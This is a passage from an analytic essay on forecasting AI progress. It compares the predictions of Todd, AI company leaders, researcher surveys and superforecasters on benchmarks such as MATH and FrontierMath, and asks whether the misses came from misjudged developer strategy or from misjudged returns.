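Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd estimates that when a leader predicted a result within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

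Company leaders' forecasts can't establish whether outsiders erred by misjudging strategy. Leaders know their own plans, but they also see the results of unreleased models, so they know more about returns as well. Either kind of knowledge could have helped them. There is also reason to doubt that leaders are reliable forecasters, because they profit from optimism and may have been lucky that progress was fast.

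Todd's record is more informative, because he got the research direction right. In March 2025 he predicted that pretraining, RL, longer computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents would all keep working through 2028. All four have worked so far, and he had called agents "the next stage of scaling". Yet his predictions of what these methods would achieve by the end of 2026 were mostly on track or too slow.

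Todd gives two reasons for his missed forecasts, neither of which is about strategy. The first was a mistake about returns. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising in equal steps. A score that starts at 2% and doubles each period reaches 32% after four periods, but someone who adds two points each period expects only 10%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

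The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered the December 2024 survey, and their median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so his error was again mainly about what AI would be able to do. The researchers also had to guess whether a company would use its best systems on famous open problems. As with MATH, we can't tell from a single date how much that uncertainty affected their forecasts.

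Not every forecast was too low. Todd had correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and his forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly good. For example, they put FrontierMath at 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security. In August 2025, Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than these forecasters had expected for the end of 2025, so the errors he found were common but not universal.

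### How often strategy was the main error

Of the four cases, probably only the MATH forecast missed mainly because of a wrong assumption about strategy. Its forecasters underestimated how much effort developers would make, so their dates were too late. The same may be true of some other mathematics forecasts in Todd's comparison. In the other cases, misjudged returns caused more of the error and moved dates in both directions. Cotra's date was too late, while *AI 2027*'s forecasters twice changed their minds about how much AI would help with research.

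Errors about developers' strategy like the one made on MATH are to be expected, because a trend in past scores includes years when few people were working on the problem. If a large company then decides to work on it, progress can jump far above the trend. The risk is greatest for skills that developers have neglected but could improve quickly with known methods. Coding is no longer one of these skills, because companies have worked on it intensively for years and recent trends already reflect that effort.

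Some assumptions about strategy could instead make dates too early. The *AI 2027* forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns, but this has caused little error so far because the pauses that companies have announced last only weeks. FutureSearch's doubts that companies would put automating research first made its dates later.

Four cases is a small sample, and people tend to write retrospectives about striking misses. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI's future, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" on the whole. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of the following five years also did well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable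 history" of the first four.

Retrospectives also tend to overlook forecasts that wrongly assumed a laboratory would try to improve on a benchmark. The score stays low in these cases, and few people investigate why. An unexpected effort is easier to notice because the score jumps.
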